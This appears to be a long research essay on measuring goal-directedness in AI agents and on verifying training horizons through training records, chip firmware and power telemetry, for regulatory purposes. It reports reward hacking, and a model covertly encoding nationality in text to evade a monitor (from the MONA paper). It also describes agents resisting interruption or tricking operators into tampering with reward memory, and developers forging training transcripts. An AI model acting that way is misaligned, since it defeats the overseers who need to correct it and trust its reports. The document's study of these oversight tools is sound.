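The simplest example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which side it is on. The mouse makes one decision with two options, so a random guess scores ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that action a probability of 0.8 and scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

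| Chance of going towards the cheese | Best prediction | Random guess | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. Consistent behavior scores high on this measure, and a mouse is as unlikely to avoid the cheese every time by chance as to find it every time. Adding a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance would distinguish the two.

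The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Over ten decisions with two options each, a perfectly consistent system can score up to 6.9. At that score, its behaviour is 1,024 times as probable under the right goal as under random choice. A high score might therefore reflect the length of the task more than the system's goal-directedness, so a regulator would have to compare systems on the same task.

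MacDermott and colleagues also computed MEG for agents in a grid of 40 squares, with a cliff to avoid and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent act randomly more often. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to several along each of two edges, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence of a goal because an agent moving at random is also more likely to reach it.

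Computing the score requires running other policies in the same environment. This is easy in a small grid but very hard for an agent that sends emails and edits other people's software. A verifier who has only an agent's logs could not compute the score.

### When nobody knows the goal

A monitor will often suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore compute MEG for a whole class of possible utility functions and take the highest result. For the mouse, they need to check only three, because it can prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or not care. In a larger world, they represent the utility function with a small neural network and train it to find the goal that best explains the behaviour. This search can miss the best explanation, so it gives a lower bound on the true score.

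Almost any system looks goal-directed if enough candidate goals are considered. A program that always gives the same reply perfectly achieves the goal of giving that reply. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only goals about selected features of the world, and they warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. For the booking agent, a monitor might select the contents of the database or the agent's permissions on the server. A high score is informative, but the score can be misleadingly low if the agent is working towards something the monitor left out, so a low score is not evidence that the agent lacks goals.

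One of their theorems is useful for a monitor who can't wait long. If everything an agent does can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as it does for its goal about next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal by looking at a nearer one. But a high score for a goal about tomorrow doesn't show that the agent has a more distant goal, because an agent that cares only about tomorrow may score just as high. A short observation could therefore reveal that an agent is pursuing something without revealing how far ahead it is looking, which a rule against long-term planners depends on.

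The score also applies only to the situations in which it was measured. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well an agent's actions in new situations can be predicted from its past behaviour alone, even if a model of the world guides its choices. The same past behaviour can be consistent with different beliefs, which may lead to different actions in a new situation.

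### Comparing a model with its own abilities

MEG doesn't separate effort from skill. A clumsy agent that tries hard can get the same score as a skilled one that barely tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead ask how much of its ability a model uses for the goal it has received:

Goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (capable − random)

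A model's goal-directedness on a task can be scored as (actual − random) / (capable − random). "Actual" is the model's average reward, "random" is the average reward for random actions, and "capable" is the average reward the model would earn if it fully used its relevant abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities should give 17 cm. If the model averages 16 cm, it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A weak model can score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

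To estimate the "capable" figure, Everitt and colleagues divided tasks into parts and tested each part alone. They used a text version of Blocksworld, an environment where an agent stacks blocks. In one task, the model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can't see the heights, but it can measure a block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. One measurement of a 9 cm block is off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine measurements is off by about 0.3 cm. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors in this test and simulated 10,000 towers chosen using height estimates with errors of that size.

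Another task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions failed at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. A final version hid the heights again, so the model had to measure, plan and build.

Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, did not use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given design but no better than other models when building came at the end of a longer task.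 Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to use its full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait.

These results show that ability and tendency can differ in practice. A model that knows it should take more measurements but doesn't take them can plan better than it usually does. A test of ability alone might therefore mislead a monitor, since a later version could become much more effective by using the ability it already has.

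The method assumes that models perform as well as they can on the short tests. A model that performed below its ability throughout could appear fully goal-directed, because its low results on the short tests would lower the standard for the full task. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that neglected the towers to pursue a goal of its own would appear less goal-directed, whereas a monitor looking for unintended goals would need it to appear more so.

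An agent may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes and used probes to reconstruct its internal map of its own position and the goal's. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. The reconstruction was imprecise, so some of those matches may be coincidences. Still, a monitor who treated every wrong move as a sign that the agent lacked a goal would underestimate how goal-directed it was.

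The agent was also drawn to keys that it had not been told to collect. When the maze contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. If so, an observer could easily mistake this association for a goal.

### Initiative

Initiative means starting or continuing to act towards a goal without being told to. Neither MEG nor the Blocksworld score measures it directly. Boddy and Joseph's *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) comes closer, with three dimensions of what they call agency.

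Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, whatever each task requires. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without a person, making reasonable assumptions when it could have asked. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues its main goal when its first attempts fail. The booking agent would show rigidity if it insisted on the same database for every customer, and independence if it chose a time format without asking. It would show persistence if it found another way to take payments after a bank refused its request.

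All of these concern how an agent carries out a task it already has. An agent that finished the booking system and then began to advertise the firm on its own would show initiative in a stronger sense, but a scale for independent operation might not distinguish it from an agent that merely asks few questions. A monitor would probably want to count separately the projects that an agent starts without an instruction.

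Boddy and Joseph propose training probes to read each dimension from a model's activations, and using related probes in "agency sliders" that turn it up or down. Regulators could then set a maximum for each industry, or insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. Boddy and Joseph report no test of these probes, but they cite as precedent earlier work in which probes read and altered a chatbot's assumptions about its user, such as age and education. Persistence shows over hundreds of steps, so it might not have as simple a trace in the activations as a user's age, which a model can represent at one moment.

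It may be hard to measure agency independently of intelligence. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. If adapting to obstacles is a large part of being good at long tasks, limiting a model's persistence would also limit its usefulness.

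### Whether goals depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, any such measure describes how well an observer's model fits a system, and another observer could reasonably choose a different model.

The main difficulty in inferring goals from behaviour is deciding how finely to describe them. A mouse that runs down a corridor to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese to eat tomorrow, and its behaviour fits all of these. Adding a second mouse makes this harder, because each animal's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Looking inside the system may not help either, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small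 networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that to judge whether a system has agency, an observer has to decide where the system begins and ends, what counts as causing its own actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the description of a system with that goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) starts from the idea that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent.

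Defenders of measurement can accept much of this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that MEG's interpretation is explicit, because every score is relative to a named candidate goal. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but police can enforce a speed limit once everyone agrees to measure speed against the road. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing the frame for agency that predicts or explains the most. A regulator could also ignore distinctions that make no difference to safety. If an agent blocks every attempt to remove its server permissions, it matters little whether it wants to keep them for today or for good.

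The failed probe is less discouraging than it looks, because separately trained networks can store the same skill in very different weights. Xu and Rivera's classifier transferred to new data, perhaps because all of its models were copies of one original. Successive checkpoints from a single training run are related in the same way, so comparing them might be easier than comparing models from different companies.

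Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may have practical value in suitable settings, but their objection rules out a measure that could identify the true goal of any system. It also means that a law would have to specify the frame, including the tasks, the features of the world and the candidate goals, because a developer free to choose these could pick ones that gave a low score.

### Whether success at long tasks implies wanting

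In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that an AI system "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition doesn't depend on what is happening inside the system. He thinks that getting better at long tasks and acting more as if one wants things are nearly the same development, because long real-world tasks are full of surprises and a system that changed its target after each one would rarely finish. If he is right, a monitor could use the task time horizon as a measure of goal-directedness.

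Soares adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. For example, evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans acquired a mixture of desires that served that end until people invented birth control.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on the post. He argued that a language model already meets the post's definition of wanting X if it proposes ways to get X, and new ways when those fail. But the same model works towards Y if someone asks it for Y, so the person who writes the prompt controls what it "wants", whereas arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people can't control or test. Christiano does expect more capable systems to be more likely to want reward, or something correlated with it, but he doesn't think long tasks are the particular reason.

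Another commenter described an agent that works on a six-month objective but has a training horizon of one hour, because a person rates its actions after every hour. Such an agent might learn to want good ratings rather than the final result, so it could complete long projects without having long-term goals. The commenter conceded that it might also be less effective than an agent trained on results.

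Later research supports part of Soares's claim. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can achieve goals requiring many steps in sequence, even if it often fails, must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This connects success at long tasks with the ability to plan, but it doesn't show that the agent has a goal apart from the one it receives.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) offer evidence against a stronger version of the claim in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same problems at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias (consistent mistakes) and variance (mistakes that differ between attempts). The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Since a system pursuing the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, they expect future failures to look more like industrial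 accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, the share of error that comes from variance is a poor guide to danger. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, although it hardly errs. Such a model could pursue a goal very effectively. The "Hot Mess" experiments also measured errors against a known correct answer, so they could not reveal a goal that the researchers had not considered.

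Soares is probably right that an agent must keep returning to a target while it works on a long task, since that is close to what completing a long task means. It doesn't follow that the agent would keep pursuing that target under a different prompt, and Christiano's test of asking it for something else is a reasonable way to find out.

### What a usable indicator needs

An indicator has to be observable with the access a monitor might realistically get. Harmless systems such as thermostats should rarely meet it, so that regulators don't waste time on them. It also has to track the risk, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to agents that pursue distant goals and gain by preventing interruption.

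| Definition | Observable? | Hard to meet by accident? | Tied to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning agent | Not without a measurable threshold | No; a maintenance scheduler could qualify | Yes, if the agent is also capable enough |
| Training horizon | Yes, in the developer's records | Partly; long episodes may teach only reacting | Yes; it affects what the agent gains by avoiding shutdown |
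| Task time horizon | Yes, by testing | Yes | Partly; the goal may come from the prompt |
| Look-ahead | Only with access to activations | Yes, with a proper baseline | Weakly; plans can be in notes, and many are harmless |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | In simulations, but not from logs alone | Yes, if it excludes the system's own actions | Only for the right goal, and it may not show how distant the goal is |
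| Use of own abilities (Everitt and colleagues) | Yes, on tasks with separable parts | Yes | Weakly; it measures effort on the assigned goal |
| Rigidity, independence and persistence (Boddy and Joseph) | Not yet; the probes are untested | Unknown | Yes in principle, especially persistence |
| Behaviourist wanting (Soares) | Yes, by adding obstacles | Yes | Yes, if the target survives a new prompt |

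The training horizon and behaviourist wanting are the best measures, and each makes up for weaknesses in the other. A long training horizon shows that planning would have earned more reward, but not that the model learned to plan. To check, a monitor could give checkpoints from the run a long task, cancel or replace it halfway through, and count how often the model keeps working towards the original goal. An agent whose goal comes from the prompt should stop or switch tasks, but so might an agent that recognises the test. In that case, the record of what its developer rewarded would be more reliable evidence.

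## What the design and records of a training run show

Before an RL run begins, the developer chooses the settings and code that determine how long after an action a reward can come and still reinforce it. Anyone who can read them can work out, without testing the model, whether planning would have earned it more reward. They also need some reason to believe that the developer ran the code it showed them, which is much harder to establish.

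### How a run makes planning pay

Under discounting, a reward r that arrives k steps after an action adds γᵏ × r to the action's credit, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor per step. A small change in γ makes a large difference over a long task:

| Discount factor per step | Weight left after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
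| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose the booking agent gains 1 unit of reward by storing times in local format, which saves work, but loses 3 units 300 steps later, when the calendar link breaks as a result. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts for 3 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15 units, so training favours the shortcut. At 0.999, it counts for about 2.2 units, so training favours the format that keeps the link working.

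An inspector also has to know what counts as a step, which might be a tool call, a turn of conversation or a single token. With a discount factor of 0.999 per tool call, a reward 300 calls away keeps 74% of its value. If each call takes 300 tokens and the factor applies per token, the same reward is 90,000 steps away and is discounted to almost nothing. In a recipe without discounting, like Mellum 2's, the limit on the rollout's length sets the horizon instead.

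The number of steps in a rollout doesn't directly show how much simulated time it covers. An agent that manages a simulated shop for a year, making one decision a day, needs only 365 steps. An inspector who looked only at rollout length could mistake this year-long task for a short coding task.

Long rollouts reward planning only if early choices affect later success. A model that answers 500 unrelated questions in one rollout gains nothing by planning, because no answer changes the next question. The timing of the reward also matters. If tests run after every edit and each passing test earns a reward, the booking agent can do well by fixing whatever fails next. It does better by avoiding faults that no test has exposed yet when the only reward comes after the finished system handles a simulated week of bookings without failing.

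### Rewarding results or approving steps

A developer can also reward each step based on an overseer's judgment of it, without waiting for the result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Training reinforces each action using only the reward for that step, as if the discount factor were zero. Part of that reward is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The model can therefore learn to take steps that prepare for later ones, but only when the overseer can see how they would help.

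The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. They prove that an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to influence both its present and later situations and rewards, while their agent has an incentive to influence only the present ones.

The MONA paper tested the idea on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, which had to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model marked the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

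In another task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary RL produced a model that hardly ever triggered the monitor but passed the information on through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than the identical finances of an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA showed no such drop and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

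One experiment varied an agent's horizon in a small grid world. The agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it saw a block go in. The agent could score twice by first pushing a block in front of the camera. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but an agent with a horizon of one step never did.

Both versions in these experiments had the same model, tasks and rewards. They differed only in how far back the algorithm passed each reward, which an inspector could have read in the code before the run began. The results are good evidence that the training horizon affects what a model learns. They are weaker evidence about planning over days, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps each and the longer sequences came from a toy world.

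Approval can also reintroduce distant outcomes into training. Farquhar and colleagues tried passing each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting that copy decide, and using the result as the approval. The horizon was still one step, yet the model again learned to covertly encode nationality in the summary. At the extreme, an overseer could play out the whole task, observe the final reward and feed it back as "approval", which would recreate ordinary RL. An inspector therefore has to trace where each score comes from, because a one-step horizon setting proves little if the score for that step already contains the final outcome.

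The researchers also describe an intermediate version that counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. A regulator could write such a cut-off into a rule more easily than a discount, which gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. However, the cut-off doesn't fully exclude their influence. If it falls after ten steps, training on rewards up to step twenty still shapes the action at step ten, and this indirectly affects the credit for step one.

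MONA probably reduces performance somewhat. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, and it would have been unlikely to learn that move from an overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, so few developers have a reason to use it yet. MONA also doesn't prevent harmful actions that take only one step.

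### An episode that ends before the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops the theory of Boxed Myopic AI, which limits the agent's horizon to a whole episode instead of a single step. A human operator in a sealed room types the rewards, and any steps left when the operator leaves earn zero reward. The agent could therefore gain by persuading the operator to stay, but power over the outside world would come too late to earn it any reward.

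This argument has a gap. A capable agent might hypothesize that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, not the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all of the agent's experience equally well. The agent could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the memory.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's remedy is to make the agent favour explanations of the world that need little memory during an episode. An explanation in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of those events, so it should need more memory. They prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles on a harmless explanation approaches 1 as the penalty on memory becomes more severe. The proof assumes that sufficiently accurate harmful explanations always take more memory than the truth.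 Their empirical support for this assumption is indirect. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

The guarantee covers only the long run. The algorithm is also far too demanding to build, because it would have to simulate the entire world. A later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), gives only informal arguments about how the agent would behave before it settled. The theory is therefore not evidence that a language model with short episodes would be harmless.

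An inspector can look for any route by which later events can affect the reward for an episode. If someone scores an episode a week later, after seeing its results, the agent can gain from events long after its last action. An agent can also gain from what happens after a session ends if the developer links several short sessions through notes that the agent leaves itself, and gives them all one reward at the end. In either case, the training horizon could be longer than an hour even if the settings show a one-hour limit.

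### What an inspector could read

An inspector with full access would have several kinds of record to compare:

| Record | What an inspector could learn | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Whether rewards follow results or approval, and how late they come | Missing a forecast of later results inside the score for one step |
| Discount and credit rules | How quickly later rewards lose weight | Misreading the unit of a step |
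| Task environments | Whether early choices affect later success | Judging a task by its name |
| Distribution of rollout lengths | How much of the run went into long tasks | Relying on the average |
| Tools and memory | Whether the agent can keep notes, use sub-agents or resume old work | Treating ordinary tools as signs of a planner |
| Checkpoints | When an ability appeared | Comparing too few of them |

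The average length of rollouts in a training run can hide many long ones. If 99% of rollouts are 10,000 tokens long and 1% are 700,000, the average is only 16,900, although the long rollouts contain 41% of all the tokens. In a run of 100 million rollouts, that 1% would be a million attempts at long tasks.

Task names are also a poor guide. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* lists practice in software engineering, terminal use, web search, professional knowledge work and general tool use, among others. "Terminal use" could mean typing one command or administering a server for a month. An inspector could find out by running the environment itself. For example, the inspector could try two simple programs in it, one that always takes the action with the best immediate reward and another that searches ahead. If searching ahead earns far more, the environment rewards planning.

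This check would catch an incentive that the developer didn't intend or notice. It works best in games and simulations with clear rules. In an environment where an agent edits a large code base, writing a program that searches ahead is nearly as hard as building the agent.

### Checking that the records are true

A developer who wanted to hide a planner could hand over records of a different run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that would make this difficult by requiring developers to account for weights that their chips have recorded.

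Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the portion of the model's weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy and keep the hash where the developer couldn't change it. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in innocuous weights just before each copy.

The developer would keep a transcript of each run, with its settings, random seed, training data in order and a series of checkpoints. When an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to provide the matching weights and the transcript of the run that produced them. The verifier would then choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result was close to the later checkpoint. The verifier could not require an exact match, because small differences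 in how hardware does arithmetic make even identical runs diverge.

*SciCheck* (2026) explains that a verifier can't check a training run by retraining the model from scratch and comparing the results, because two runs that faithfully follow the same procedure from different random starting weights produce different, equally valid models. Starting from a saved checkpoint with the same data in the same order avoids most of this problem, and repeating a few segments takes much less compute than repeating the whole run.

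Shavit's system also needs a register of who owns which chips, and occasional physical inspections to find tampering. The number of inspections needed depends heavily on the size of the run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a forbidden run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will hold at least one snapshot from the past month. A randomly chosen chip from the company's 100,000 therefore has about a 3.8% chance of exposing the run. Inspecting 60 chips over the year gives a 1 − 0.962⁶⁰ ≈ 90% chance of catching it.

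A run the size of GPT-3, about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, would occupy only ten of those chips for a year, and catching it would take roughly 24,000 inspections. Training on long tasks can use even less compute. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, and by the same formula, catching a run of that size would take about 76,000 inspections a year, or three-quarters of the company's chips. Physical sampling is therefore practical for the largest pretraining runs but not for modest RL runs. For those, a verifier would have to rely on chips that report their snapshots remotely, and an owner with enough skill and physical access could corrupt the reports.

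If the transcript is genuine, a verifier can use it to check much more specific facts about a training run than a compute count would reveal. Shavit mentions that a verifier could determine the share of training steps that used RL. He gives the example of a rule that a model trained with more than a certain amount of RL on writing code must not exceed a certain benchmark score. Checking a rule about discount factors or episode length would require the same methods.

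### Why RL runs are harder to verify

The scheme's main weakness is that a developer might construct a false transcript that passes the checks. For instance, the transcript could describe one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would block this by requiring every run to start from random weights that a known procedure generates from a short seed. But researchers have found ways to fool earlier methods of this kind, and he leaves finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

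As a safeguard, the developer can commit to the settings and data before training by having the chips record a hash of them. The developer then can't invent a false history that ends at the recorded weights, because it would have to do so before anyone knows what those weights will be. Shavit notes that it isn't obvious how to extend this to online RL, in which the model produces its own training data during the run.

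A developer could still commit beforehand to the reward code, the tasks and the limits on rollouts, which contain most of the evidence about the training horizon. It could add a hash of each batch of rollouts before training on it. A verifier would then check that the declared version of the model generated the rollouts, that the declared code produced their recorded rewards, and that the update produced the next weights. In a run like Beam's, where the training tokens came from versions of the model that were five updates old on average, the records would have to show which version generated each token.

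*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) tests part of this on a small scale, using two environments and eight random seeds. Its system records every action and update in a chain of hashes, so that a later change to one entry would break the chain. A verifier then repeats each recorded action in the environment and compares the resulting state and reward with the log. The paper states that this does not establish that the program writing the log recorded the run truthfully. Repeating an action would be harder for an agent that searches the live web, because a page may have changed since the original run.

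Other researchers are trying to reduce the computing that verification requires. *OVIG* (2026) divides a run into intervals and has the developer commit to the full training state at the end of each, so that a verifier can repeat any interval alone. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine occasional repeats with quick "fingerprints" of the model's behaviour, and let a verifier ask whether particular data were in the training set. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, whereas Beam has 501 billion.

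Spot checks could easily miss a short burst of training on long tasks. If a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and lies about ten of them, a verifier who repeats 100 intervals at random has about a 65% chance of choosing at least one false one. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to repeat about 260 intervals, more than a quarter of the run. Ten intervals might be enough to matter, given that 48 training steps made Alibaba's model noticeably better at building repositories.

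### Secrecy, cost and readiness

The records that would reveal a planner are ones a developer badly wants to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments may one day guard AI code and weights as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons.

Shavit's solution is a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer gives the verifier only hashes of its transcripts. Later, the developer loads the real transcript into the cluster, which checks it against the hashes, repeats the selected segments and reports only whether the run followed the rules. To answer a question about planning, the cluster could report something as brief as the longest delay between an action and a reward, so the verifier wouldn't have to see the tasks.

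Building a cluster that rival governments both trust would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that developers could start keeping registries of transcripts within a year, but that a way to repeat parts of runs would take one to five years to develop. These estimates concern pretraining, and the report leaves post-training for possible later agreements. It notes that governments can start verification sooner if they give up some secrecy and let inspectors read the code directly, which needs little new technology.

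Special hardware might reduce the need for a trusted cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can run agreed checks without exposing the developer's data. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had or hadn't trained on a certain dataset.

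O'Gara and colleagues list several obstacles. Security features usually protect a chip's owner from outsiders, but here the owner is the possible attacker and has physical access to the chip. Researchers still don't know how to make such proofs work across large numbers of GPUs, or how to verify a dataset when only some of the GPUs handle it. RL presumably makes this worse, since the chips that generate rollouts may be in a different building from the chips that train on them.

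*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both proof of learning and the verification of training data as open problems. Progress since then has been slow. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still ranked cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, and cited estimates that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widely used.

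Storing checkpoints also adds to the cost. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model of Beam's size takes about a terabyte, not counting the extra data needed to resume training, so 1,000 checkpoints would take about a petabyte. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% increase in their computing costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

The system would also not cover some chips. Many older ones lack the necessary security features, and the firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. Shavit would exempt some chips until someone solves this problem, perhaps with help from outside signals such as power draw.

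A domestic regulator could rely much less on elaborate technical proofs, because it can require a company to keep records, question its employees and prosecute anyone who falsifies records, as financial regulators do. Many people work on a large training run, and a false account of it would have to match what all of them say in interviews. The technical proofs matter most between countries that can't prosecute each other's companies.

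### What true records would still miss

A model can learn to plan just by imitating people who plan, so even accurate records could make a planner look harmless. Farquhar and colleagues concede a similar point about short horizons, noting that models trained only to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another, makes this problem worse. Reflection used on-policy distillation to merge several expert models, including one it had trained with RL on agentic tasks. In this technique, a student model writes text and a teacher model scores each token. The student's records would show immediate feedback on single tokens, but that feedback might pass on habits the teacher learned from tasks with hundreds of steps. An inspector would therefore need the records of every model that supplied data, scores or starting weights, including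 models from other companies.

Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. Beam became better at finding information on the web before it had practised any web browsing. That skill carried over between kinds of task, not from short tasks to long ones, but it makes transfer to longer tasks plausible. A short training horizon makes it less likely that a run produced a planner, but doesn't rule it out.

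Reading the training data can also miss problems, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. The rollout text might contain further clues, but reading it means studying the model's behaviour rather than the design of its training.

False alarms would probably be more common than missed planners. Reflection and Alibaba both train models on long software tasks, and any company that wants to sell a capable coding agent has a strong reason to do the same. Regulators who investigated every long-horizon training run would spend most of their time on ordinary commercial products.

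A more selective check would examine how the environment scores interrupted rollouts. If an agent gets no reward when someone stops it halfway, and some of its actions make stopping less likely, training will strengthen those actions. If the developer instead discards interrupted rollouts, training will strengthen them much less. Two coding agents with equally long tasks could differ in this respect, and that difference is directly relevant to Cohen's reason for fearing long-term planners.

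## What chip telemetry and power measurements show

Training a large model uses a lot of electricity, even if the developer withholds or falsifies its training records. Workload classification uses outside signals such as power draw to infer what kind of job a chip or cluster is running. Three studies from 2026 suggest that a monitor can distinguish training from other work quite reliably, at least for the kinds of training they tested, which do not appear to include reinforcement learning on language models.

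### Why training leaves a physical trace

A chip that runs a model does forward passes, which compute predictions from tokens. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct each weight, and an optimizer update, which applies the corrections. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

The optimizer update is brief but easy to recognise. The chip spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory, so it does little arithmetic and its power draw dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update was the most distinctive feature of training.

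Training on many chips adds a regular cycle to their power draw. Each chip computes corrections from its own share of the data, and then all the chips must combine their results before any of them can go on. They draw more power while computing than while communicating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, with computing taking up 55–80% of each cycle and power falling by about 30% during communication.

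A meter on a whole building can detect this rhythm because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. If 10,000 chips each swing by 100 watts in step, the building's draw swings by a million watts. If they fluctuate independently, most of the swings cancel out, and the total fluctuates by only about 100 × √10,000 = 10,000 watts. Inference usually has no steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps changing which requests each chip processes.

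### The chip's own counters

Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers could act as record keepers, verifiers and sometimes enforcers of rules on AI. Providers would then need to know which customers were training models. Earlier experiments had distinguished machine learning from other computing when nobody was trying to hide it, and Patel and colleagues had found in a 2023 analysis of Microsoft's cloud that training and inference drew power in different patterns. But providers still had no well-tested tool for recognising training.

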